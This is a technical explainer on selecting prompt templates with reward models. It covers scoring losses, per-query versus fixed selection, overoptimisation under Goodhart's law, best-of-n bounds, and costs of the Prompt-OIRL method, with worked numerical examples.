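# Choosing prompt templates with reward models

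## What it means to choose a template with a learned score

A prompt template is fixed text that a developer combines with each incoming question before passing both to a language model. It can be a one-line instruction, a long system prompt or a set of worked examples. Its wording affects how often the model answers correctly, and wording that helps on one question can hurt on another. One way to choose among several templates is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a score for how good each result will be, and then use the template with the highest score.

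### Templates in practice

A template is text with a gap for the question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably models answer when the wording varies, marks the gap as {input}. One of its templates puts the words "The answer is:" after the question. Another contains the instruction "Think step by step, then give the letter of the correct answer". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, write the general form as $[I, T, e_1, \dots, e_k; x]$, where $I$ is an instruction, $T$ is text that steers the intermediate reasoning, each $e$ is a worked example (a sample question with its answer), and $x$ is the new question. A template without worked examples drops the $e$ terms.

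The most famous template is the sentence "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that placing it at the start of the model's answer raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. The same sentence slightly lowered accuracy on two other sets, from 72.2% to 69.6% on the easier sums of AddSub and from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA.

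Another common template asks the model to split a problem into simpler subproblems. The idea comes from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which uses worked examples to show the model how to do this. The model then solves the subproblems in order, with its earlier answers in the prompt. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) uses a one-line version that begins "First, decompose the question into several sub-questions that need to be solved".

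Sun and colleagues also print individual grade-school maths problems with the answers that GPT-3.5 gave under different templates. In one, 30 bees leave a hive, half as many return, 60 more leave, and then every bee still outside comes back. Asked how many return at the end, the model correctly answered 75 when given the bare question, but 45 under the step-by-step template. Another problem asks how fast a man runs if he covers 60 miles a week, running for 3 hours on one day and half as long on each of two others. The model got the correct answer, 10 miles per hour, under the step-by-step template, but answered 3.33 when given the bare question because it divided one day's distance by the whole week's hours. Templates with nearly the same meaning can also produce different answers. On a problem about how many tomato vines a couple needs, the model answered 3 with "Let's think step by step"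 and the correct 21 with a template beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way".

These are single answers, and a model can answer the same question differently on a second try, so luck may explain some of them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, avoided this problem by asking GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times per wording. One wording was "Please answer the following question" and the other was "I order you to answer the following question". On one question the two differed by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Those are the extremes of the set, but gaps that wide over 100 runs are far too large to be noise. Averaged over all 198 questions, the difference was negligible, so a developer who looked only at averages would have concluded that the choice did not matter.

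How much a better template can improve results depends on the model and the task. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 the same olympiad problems in nine styles, with nine runs of each. On one problem, the mean score ranged from 57.7 out of 100, for a prompt written as if to a student, to 79.4, for a prompt that framed the task as a contest against other solvers. On a different problem, a style built from direct commands had the highest mean, but that lead may be chance, because style had a significant effect on only two of the five tasks after correction for multiple tests. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, ran eight reasoning models on 1,037 past questions from the law-school admission test under three quite different prompts and found no significant overall effect of the prompt for any model.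 The strongest models scored about 97 to 99% with every prompt, so a better template could have improved their scores only slightly.

### Two selection problems

The *task model* is the language model that answers the question. The *candidate pool*, $\mathcal{P}$, is the finite set of templates to choose from. The *task reward*, $R(x,p)$, measures what the developer wants from the task model's answer to question $x$ under template $p$. For a maths problem, it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's answers vary from run to run, it is the probability of a right answer. The *proxy reward*, $s(x,p)$, is a learned score used in place of the task reward when the task reward cannot be observed.

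*Fixed selection* means choosing one template for every question:

$$\bar{p} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\,[R(x,p)]$$

In words: average each template's task reward over the expected questions, then take the template with the best average. This is the usual meaning of prompt optimisation, and Li and colleagues define the problem this way in their survey. *Per-query selection* drops the average and makes a new choice each time:

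$$p^*(x) = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(x,p)$$

The goal is to use, for each question, the template under which the task model does best. Sun and colleagues point out that a perfect per-query choice can never do worse than a fixed template, since it does at least as well on every question.

Suppose that the questions are half algebra and half counting, and that the pool holds two templates. The success rates are:

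| | Algebra | Counting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Template B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| The better template for each kind | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Both templates average 70%, so fixed selection gets 70% with either one. Using A for algebra and B for counting gives 85%, and the extra 15 points come entirely from matching templates to questions.

The gain shrinks when the scorer sometimes picks the worse template. If it picks the better one with probability $q$ for both kinds of question, overall accuracy is $85q + 55(1-q)$ percent, since the worse template solves 60% of the algebra questions and 50% of the counting questions. Accuracy is 79% at $q = 0.8$ and 70% at $q = 0.5$, which is equivalent to choosing at random. Below that, the developer would do better to use either template for every question.

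The 85% figure rests on the assumption that, under a given template, all algebra questions have the same chance of success, and that all counting questions do too. Published ceilings are often more generous, counting a question as solved if any of the candidate templates gets it right. If A and B fail independently of each other, at least one of them succeeds on 96% of the algebra questions and 90% of the counting questions, or 93% overall. But reaching 93% requires knowing afterwards which answer was correct, and no choice made beforehand from the kind of question alone can beat 85%.

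Research on the related problem of choosing which language model should answer a question has found the same gap. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues that a high ceiling shows only that different models in the pool answer different questions correctly, and leaves open whether any rule applied before answering can pick the right model for each question. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods for choosing models on five benchmarks and finds that many reach a similar accuracy, far below the ceiling. More training data and larger encoders helped only modestly. The paper suggests this is because all these methods must predict success from the question alone, before any model has attempted it. The numbers may not carry over to templates, but a scorer that rates templates before the task model has answered works under the same restriction.

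### Why a learned score

A learned score substitutes for the task reward $R(x,p)$ when that reward is unavailable. During development the reward is often available, because a benchmark comes with an answer key. For fixed selection, the developer can then run each template on the benchmark and count right answers. In use, a person who asks a maths question does not supply the solution, so the developer cannot evaluate $R(x,p)$ for that question.

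The other reason is cost. Even if answers can be checked, trying all $K$ templates means running the task model $K$ times for every question. Sun and colleagues put the cost of testing one template on 10,000 questions with GPT-3.5 at about one US dollar in 2023. At that rate, a search over thousands of wordings would cost thousands of dollars.

The developer therefore trains $s$ on past cases where the outcome is known and, for a new question, uses the template that maximises $s(x,p)$ instead of $R(x,p)$. This substitution is the method's weak point, because maximising $s$ can select overrated templates as readily as good ones. Selection can then raise the proxy reward while the task reward stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

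### Two ways to train the score

Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer that turns the final internal state into one number. The meaning of that number depends on the training data.

Some data consist of right/wrong labels. Whenever researchers benchmark $K$ templates on $N$ questions, they produce $N \times K$ records of a question, a template and whether the answer was correct. Sun and colleagues train their scorer, Prompt-OIRL, on such leftovers. Let $r$ be the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $s$ the model's score. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

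$$L = -\big[\, r \log \sigma(s) + (1-r)\log(1-\sigma(s)) \,\big]$$

A score of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance of success. The loss is 0.13 if the answer was right and 2.13 if it was wrong, in which case training pushes the score down. The labels depend on the task model that produced the answers, so a scorer trained on one model's answers may give misleading scores when a developer switches to another model.

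For many tasks there is no right answer to label, but people can still say which of two results they prefer. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden score $s_i$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

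Two items with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison. An item that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The items are usually two answers to the same question, but they can also be two templates for it.

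The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a given question leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and, strictly, can't be compared across questions. A developer can use them to rank the candidates for one question, but not to detect that all of them are bad. A score trained with cross-entropy can in principle reveal this because it converts into an estimated probability of success. If the best template in the pool gets 15%, it may be wiser to use a stronger model.

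The kind of label does not determine the loss. Lambert notes that one can also pair a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same problem and train on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. The resulting model ranks answers by correctness, but its scores still have no fixed zero point.

### Three kinds of scorer

Scorers also differ in what they take as input, and this decides how much evidence they have and how much they cost to run. For a pool of $K$ templates:

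| | Input | When it runs | Task-model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template scorer | Question and template | Before any answer exists | 1 |
| Answer scorer | Question and finished answer | After every template has produced an answer | $K$ |
| LLM judge | Question, finished answer or answers, and grading instructions | After every template has produced an answer | $K$, plus the judge's own calls |

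A *template scorer* rates every template in the pool, and the task model then runs once, using the highest-rated template. An *answer scorer* needs an answer from each of the $K$ templates and returns the highest-scoring answer. Using an answer scorer is a form of best-of-$n$, which means drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, except that here the variety comes from the templates. Any gain over a single fixed template may come from better wording or simply from having $K$ tries, so a fair comparison would also give the fixed template $K$ tries.

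An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to grade outputs, without special training for the job. Lambert reproduces a widely used judge prompt, which instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy and other qualities, ignore their order and length, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, classes judges as generative reward models and distinguishes pointwise scoring, which grades each answer separately, from pairwise scoring, which compares two answers. With six templates, pointwise scoring takes six judge calls, a pairwise knockout takes five, and comparing every pair takes fifteen, in addition to generating the six answers.

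Sun and colleagues compared the monetary cost of the template scorer with that of a self-critique method, in which the task model answers under every template and then checks each of its own answers, for a total of $2K$ calls. On GPT-3.5, self-critique cost about 14 times as much per question as the template scorer with six templates, and about 165 times as much with 110. With fixed selection, the developer can run an answer scorer or a judge once over a batch of trial questions, choose a template, and then pay for only one task-model call per question.

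## What theory says about selecting by an imperfect score

Per-query selection uses a score only to rank the templates for a single question. Training losses and the usual accuracy checks also measure other things, so a score can do well on them and still lead to poor choices. Most of the reasons take only a few lines of algebra to show.

### Predicting success and choosing well

Any table of scores for questions and templates splits into four parts:

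$$s(x,p) = m + a(x) + b(p) + c(x,p)$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a(x)$ is how far question $x$ lies above or below it regardless of template, $b(p)$ is how far template $p$ lies above or below it regardless of question, and $c(x,p)$ is the remainder, called the interaction. In the algebra-and-counting example, the average success rate is 70%, algebra questions are 5 points easier than average, and counting questions are 5 points harder. The two templates are equal overall, so $b$ is zero. Template A does 15 points better on algebra and 15 points worse on counting than these averages imply, and template B does the reverse, so the interaction is 15 points.

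For a given question, $m$ and $a(x)$ are the same for every template, so they cannot affect which one comes top. Without an interaction only $b(p)$ is left, and the scorer picks the same template for every question. If the four parts describe the task reward instead of the score, the most that per-query selection can add to the best fixed template is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p\,(b(p)+c(x,p))\big] - \max_p\, b(p)$$

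This is zero when there is no interaction and 15 points in the example.

Some scorers are additive by construction. Suppose a developer turns the question and the template into two lists of numbers, joins the lists and fits a linear model. The score is then a weighted sum of the question's numbers plus a weighted sum of the template's numbers, so it ranks the templates in the same order for every question, however much training data is used. For the ranking to depend on the question, the model must include products of numbers from the two lists, or a nonlinear layer.

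A scorer can also predict success very well and be useless for selection. Take four equally common kinds of question:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy algebra | 95% | 85% |
| Easy counting | 85% | 95% |
| Hard algebra | 25% | 15% |
| Hard counting | 15% | 25% |

One scorer outputs 0.9 for every easy question and 0.2 for every hard one. As forecasts of success or failure, its scores are right 85% of the time. But templates A and B always tie, so the choice between them is random and the task model answers 55% of questions correctly. A second scorer ignores difficulty and outputs 0.6 for the better-matched template and 0.5 for the other. It forecasts success every time and is right only 55% of the time, but it picks the best template for every question, which raises the task model's accuracy to 60%. Shifting the first scorer's outputs by 0.01 in favour of the wrong template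 leaves its forecasts 85% right but lowers the task model's accuracy to 50%, the lowest possible for this pool.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect for an LLM judge. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with stored reference scores. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. In the algebra-and-counting example, that would mean going from 70% to about 73%, when 85% is possible.

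The trouble was partly that the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and scored two-thirds of the pairs as ties. When it compared two answers directly instead, ties fell to 4%, and the share of the gain it captured rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. The 61% is inflated because the test compared only two answers at a time and included 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful.

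Interactions between questions and methods do seem to be common. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable reasoning results are, found that question difficulty and interactions between the question and the reasoning system were among the largest sources of variance in scores. The systems were models and reasoning strategies, so the finding is only suggestive for templates. Per-query selection helps only where the ranking of templates changes between questions, and a large statistical interaction need not change it. If template A always adds 1 to the log-odds of success, it raises the success rate from 50% to 73% on one question but only from 95% to 98% on another, and A is the right choice for both.

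### The winner's score is too high

Even a score that is right on average for every template will overstate the one it selects. Suppose that all the templates in a pool have a true accuracy of 70%, and that each score equals the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A developer who tests each template on its own set of 84 questions gets errors of about this size, since $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/84} = 0.05$. The template with the highest score is the one with the luckiest error. Its expected overstatement is

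$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] = 0.05 \times m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws: 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. The winner therefore looks better than it is by about 0.08 with 10 candidates and 0.13 with 100. A developer would report 78% or 83% for a template that gets 70%.

The overstatement is smaller when the errors are positively correlated rather than independent. If the developer tests all the templates on the same questions, an easy sample raises every score together, which doesn't help any one template win. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the overstatement for 10 candidates falls from 0.08 to 0.05.

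When templates differ in true accuracy, selection finds better ones, but the gains grow slowly with the number of candidates if the differences are small compared with the errors. Suppose the true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the independent errors still have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10 candidates, the winner's score is 0.083 above the pool's average, of which 0.011 reflects higher true accuracy. With 100 candidates, the lead is 0.135, of which 0.019 reflects higher true accuracy. Testing ten times as many templates therefore raises the winner's score by about five percentage points, but its true accuracy by less than one.

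A developer who picks one template for all queries can correct for luck in the winner's score by testing it again on fresh questions, where that luck gives it no advantage. When a template is chosen for each query, the developer can't recheck every choice in use, but can compare the chosen templates' scores with actual outcomes on a held-out set.

### When more candidates make the result worse

In the last example the true accuracy still rises with the size of the pool. It can fall if the errors are larger for the worse templates. Suppose that one well-tested template has a true accuracy of 0.70, which its score matches exactly. The developer adds untested templates with a true accuracy of 0.60 and independent errors of 0.10:

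| Untested templates added | Winner's average score | Winner's average true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They attribute the problem to compression: a single number has to represent many qualities, so very different answers can get the same score, and a strong search finds the ones that are easiest to produce.

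The classic study of reward-model overoptimisation in language models is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites it for the finding that training can favour answers with ever higher scores while an independent measure of quality declines. A flawed score does not always cause this decline. Wahi points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

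Theorists have since worked out how bad best-of-$n$ can get. In Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a model draws $N$ independent answers to a question and a reward model picks one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the scores over the answers that the model typically gives. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most

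$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

where $C$ is large if the model rarely gives the answers that the comparison policy would give. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates, which shrinks $C/N$. They also make it likelier that a badly overrated answer is among them, which is why $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ grows. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss really does grow at that rate.

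The growth is much faster than in the example with normal errors because the theorem allows the errors to be concentrated in rare answers. For example, a reward model could be exactly right except about one kind of worthless answer, which it scores 1, higher than any other. If this answer appears once in 400 draws, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{1/400} = 0.05$, the same as before. The worthless answer is selected whenever it appears, which happens 22% of the time with 100 draws, 63% with 400 and 92% with 1,000. Measuring the average error on ordinary answers does little to reveal this problem.

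The theorem assumes independent draws from a single distribution, and a fixed pool of $K$ templates is a list. For a list there is an even simpler bound. Let $p^*$ be the best template, $\hat p$ the one with the highest score, and $e$ the error of each score. Since $\hat p$ scores at least as high as $p^*$,

$$R(x,p^*) - R(x,\hat p) \;\le\; |e(p^*)| + |e(\hat p)| \;\le\; \sqrt{2K}\,\varepsilon$$

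where $\varepsilon$ is now the root-mean-square error over the pool for that question. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the loss is at most 0.22 for 10 templates and 0.71 for 100. These are worst cases, but they need no assumption about normality or independence. A small pool limits the damage that a bad score can do.

Huang and colleagues also propose an alternative to taking the top-scoring answer. Their algorithm gives each answer a weight based on how far its score exceeds a threshold, then samples an answer according to the weights. Its guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as they drew more answers, while their algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

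Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-$n$. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and prove that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an $N$ still leads to overoptimisation. They address this by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction, for example one of the best 10 out of 100.

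Each of these methods has a setting to tune ($N$, the threshold or the fraction). Tuning it well requires a trustworthy measure of the task reward, which a developer may have for maths problems but not for open-ended advice. The theorems also assume that the score is accurate on typical answers from the model in use, and a new template can change which answers are typical.

### Scores under different templates may not share a scale

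Reward models trained on comparisons have a further weakness that more comparisons of the same kind would not fix. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes. Such a constant can change the outcome when a developer pools answers to different prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*. A developer choosing between templates may be pooling answers in this way without noticing.

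Whether it does depends on what the reward model reads. Write $T_p(x)$ for the question wrapped in template $p$, and suppose that the reward model reads $T_p(x)$ followed by the answer $y$. If both answers in every training pair come with the same wrapped prompt, then for any function $k$ the two scores

$$r(T_p(x),\,y) \quad\text{and}\quad r(T_p(x),\,y) + k(x,p)$$

have exactly the same loss. Training therefore does not determine how scores under one template compare with scores under another. Suppose a reward model gives these scores on one question:

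| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under template A | 2 | 0 |
| Under template B | 5 | 3 |

The right answer scores 2 higher than the wrong one under either template, so both rows fit the training data equally well. But if the task model answers correctly under A and wrongly under B, the wrong answer scores higher, 3 to 2.

This is an inference from the known invariance, and it shows only that the loss does not prevent such errors. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, which may keep the constants close together in practice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far apart they can be. An open reward model scored identical answers twice, with only the race or gender in the prompt changed. The score was about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white person or a man.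 Ignoring direction, the average shift was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender. If two answers to the same prompt differed by 0.51, the higher-scoring one would have a 62% chance of being preferred. Changing the template usually alters many more words, so it could shift scores further, though Demir and colleagues did not test this.

The shift also depended partly on the answer. Answers got a small bonus under the prompt that had produced them, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Subtracting a single constant for each prompt would not remove this bonus.

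The easiest remedy is to score every answer against the bare question. All the candidates then share one prompt, and the constant cancels. Demir and colleagues do much the same in training. They score the answers to both versions of a prompt under one version, after adjusting any words for race or gender in the answers. The drawback is that the reward model no longer sees the template's instructions, which is fine if the template is only a means of getting the right answer. If the template also contains a real requirement, such as a word limit, the developer should show that requirement to the reward model with every candidate.

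Training on comparisons across templates also works. If one answer in a pair comes from template $p$ and the other from $p'$, the loss contains $k(x,p) - k(x,p')$, so the data determine this difference. The pairs must connect all the templates, directly or through other templates, which takes at least five pairs per question for six templates.

There is some evidence that reward models improve when trained on comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) used a stronger reward model in place of human annotators and found that these pairs gave better results than pairs from the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. Such comparisons make sense only if the annotator judges all answers on one scale, an assumption that *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states explicitly. Comparing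 two templates on the same question is less demanding, since both answers address the same request.

A template scorer avoids the problem if each training pair compares two templates for the same question. The question is then the prompt and the template is the item, so the only free constant is one that all the templates share.

### Changing weights, selecting answers and changing prompts

Wahi compares three ways to raise a score: training the model's weights, selecting among its answers, and changing its prompt. Using a template scorer changes the prompt, while running every template and keeping the best answer also selects among answers.

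In this framework, a policy $\pi$ gives a probability to each possible answer, and $\pi_0$ is the policy before optimisation. The proxy gap, $g(\pi)$, is the average proxy reward minus the average task reward. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the other direction.) The distance from the starting policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$d(\pi,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

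It is zero when the two policies are the same, and large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave.

If the error of the score always lies in an interval of width $M$, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d(\pi,\pi_0)/2}$$

The proof combines two bounds. The average of a quantity with range $M$ can change by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by $\sqrt{d/2}$. If both rewards are between 0 and 1, the error is between −1 and 1, so $M = 2$, and a divergence of 0.02 limits the change in the gap to 0.2.

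For best-of-$n$, the divergence satisfies $d \le \log n - (n-1)/n$, a limit Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. This limit is 0.19 for two draws, 0.64 for four and 1.40 for ten. At four draws, the bound on the change in the gap is already 1.13, more than the whole reward scale. The bound on the gap also requires both rewards to be on the same scale with a known range, and raw Bradley–Terry scores meet neither condition.

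A method with a small divergence from the starting policy is not necessarily safer than one with a large divergence. Wahi's counterexample has three possible answers, all worthless, which the starting policy gives with equal probability. The score wrongly gives 1 to the second answer and 0 to the others. One class of policies contains the starting policy and $(0.7, 0.15, 0.15)$, which has a divergence of 0.280. Another contains the starting policy and $(0.33, 0.40, 0.27)$, which has a divergence of 0.013. The largest proxy gap is 0.33 in the first class and 0.40 in the second, because the more distant policy moves probability away from the overrated answer and the nearer one moves probability towards it.

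If one class of policies contains another, its largest possible gap is at least as large as the other's. Adding templates to a pool can therefore raise the worst-case gap but never lower it, regardless of which template the selection method finds.

Wahi's numerical illustration shows how much depends on where the errors lie. It has five possible answers and two flawed scores:

| Answer | Starting probability | Task reward | Score A | Score B |
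|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates two rare answers. Score B overrates the most common one. The average task reward at the start is 0.31. Wahi's formula gives the following averages for best-of-$n$ with score A:

| Draws | Score A | Task reward |
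|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight draws often include answer c but rarely answer e. By 100 draws, the task reward is lower than without selection. With score B, selection never helps, and two draws already cut the task reward to 0.18.

Wahi represents prompts with a family of policies that can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only up to a limit. With score A, this family ends at a task reward of 0.60, because the limit keeps it from concentrating on answer e. With score B, the task reward ends at 0.04 while the score reaches 0.87. Limiting a method therefore protects only against errors that lie out of its reach. Wahi does not claim that real prompts behave this way.

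The best-of-$n$ limit on divergence does not carry over to a change of template. It bounds only how far the selected answers diverge from the model's answers under the template in use, and a one-line change to the original template can change those answers almost completely. Suppose a certain kind of answer has a probability of 0.001 under the original template and 0.5 under a new one. The divergence between the two is 2.76 with a single draw, for which the best-of-$n$ limit is zero.

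One also cannot add the two divergences, because, as Wahi notes, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. If this kind of answer scores higher, best-of-2 under the new template raises its probability to 0.75. The divergence from the new template is only 0.13, but the divergence from the original is 4.62, much more than 2.76 plus 0.13.

A weaker limit still holds for a fixed pool. No selection rule can make any answer more than $K$ times as likely as it would be if one of the $K$ templates were picked at random, so the divergence from random picking is at most $\log K$. For 10 templates that is 2.3, which is too large for the bound on the proxy gap to be useful when $M = 2$. Limits on template length or the number of edits are weaker still, since they do not directly control the divergence.

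### How far prompts can fall short of fine-tuning

Even with a perfect score, a template can only bring out what the task model can do. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares the best possible prompting of a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, with fine-tuning the same model. A second language model, the prompter, rewrites the question $x$ as $x'$, and the frozen model answers $x'$. The reward depends on the answer and the original question, so this avoids the problem of separate scales.

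The prompter maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from a starting prompter $\rho_0$. The best solution is

$$\rho^*(x'|x) \propto \rho_0(x'|x)\, \exp\big(R(x,x')/\lambda\big)$$

where $R(x,x')$ is the average reward of the frozen model's answers to $x'$. If $\rho_0$ picks at random from a pool of templates, this is a soft version of per-query selection. For two templates with success rates of 90% and 60%, it uses the better one 57% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it always uses the better one.

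Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward, $\pi_F$ the frozen model, $\pi^*$ the ideally fine-tuned model and TV the total variation distance. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the average reward under the best prompter falls short of the average reward after fine-tuning by at most

$$r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi^*(\cdot|x),\pi_F(\cdot|x))\big] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot|x),\pi_F(\cdot|x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\|\rho_0)\big]$$

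The distance between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_F$ reflects how much fine-tuning would change the model, and no prompt can alter that distance. The distance between the answers to $x$ and to $x'$ reflects how much the starting prompter's rewrites change the answers. The KL term lowers the bound to account for improvement over the starting prompter. If the two distances average 0.3 and 0.2, $r_{\max}$ is 1 and the KL term is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.45.

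For hard selection from a fixed pool, the credit goes to zero with $\lambda$, because the divergence from a random pick among $K$ templates is at most $\log K$ and the credit is therefore at most $\lambda \log K$. The rest of the bound is at least the distance between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_F$, and that distance alone bounds the shortfall of the frozen model with the bare question. The theorem therefore does not show that selecting a template helps. It also does not show that prompting must fall short, because it gives only an upper bound, and Trivedi and colleagues leave a lower bound to future work.

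The theorem assumes that the reward is bounded and free of proxy error, and that the prompter is exactly optimal. A working system uses a learned score and an imperfect search, and both can add to the shortfall.

Trivedi and colleagues also trained real prompters and had GPT-4 compare the frozen model's answers with and without them. Over 12 combinations of models and datasets, with 100 samples each, the answers with a prompter won 46% to 67% of the comparisons, and those without one (the baseline) won 23% to 46%. One of the printed baseline answers begins by offering a refined version of the text for another language model. This suggests that the baseline may have received the rewriting instruction instead of the bare question, which would make the prompter look better than it is.

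## Experiments with scorers trained on correct answers

Prompt-OIRL, the method of Sun and colleagues, scores templates with a yes-or-no classifier trained on records of right and wrong answers. OIRL stands for offline inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from logged behaviour without running new trials.

### How Prompt-OIRL works

The logs cover six templates that other researchers had published. The two short ones are "The answer is:" and "Let's think step by step:". Two longer ones are instructions to work carefully step by step or to split the problem into sub-questions. The last two are instructions to imagine several experts, who either share one step at a time and leave if they notice a mistake, or discuss the problem together.

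Sun and colleagues ran these templates on three sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS) with three task models (GPT-3.5-turbo, TigerBot-13B-chat and LLaMA-2-7B-chat). Each of the nine combinations has its own scorer. On GSM8K, six templates and 7,473 training questions give 44,838 records per task model, each with a question, a template and a label marking the model's answer as right or wrong.

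An embedding model turns each question and each template into its own list of 1,536 numbers. The scorer, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, takes both lists and outputs a probability of success. Each tree sorts the records by up to ten yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain number is above 0.03, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. One tree can test numbers from both lists, so the scorer can learn that a template suits some questions and not others, which a linear model on the same inputs cannot do. Sun and colleagues also tried ordinary neural networks, but these gave the same prediction for every record.

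For a new question, the scorer picks a template without running the task model. It chooses from the training templates and some templates held out of training. The main text describes ten held-out templates, including "Approaching this logically, the steps to find the answer are:". The appendix adds 100 more that GPT-4 wrote, mostly similes such as "Like a bee pollinating flowers, let's gather the essence from each point:", for a total of 110.

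These are the costs per question, compared with self-critique, which runs and checks every template:

| Task model and unit | Method | 1 template | 6 templates | 110 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (GPU hours) | Self-critique | 0.00325 | 0.01949 | 0.35723 |
| | Prompt-OIRL | 0.00134 | 0.00134 | 0.00134 |
| TigerBot (US dollars) | Self-critique | 0.00082 | 0.00492 | 0.09029 |
| | Prompt-OIRL | 0.00034 | 0.00035 | 0.00056 |
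| GPT-3.5 (US dollars) | Self-critique | 0.00093 | 0.00558 | 0.10237 |
| | Prompt-OIRL | 0.00040 | 0.00041 | 0.00062 |

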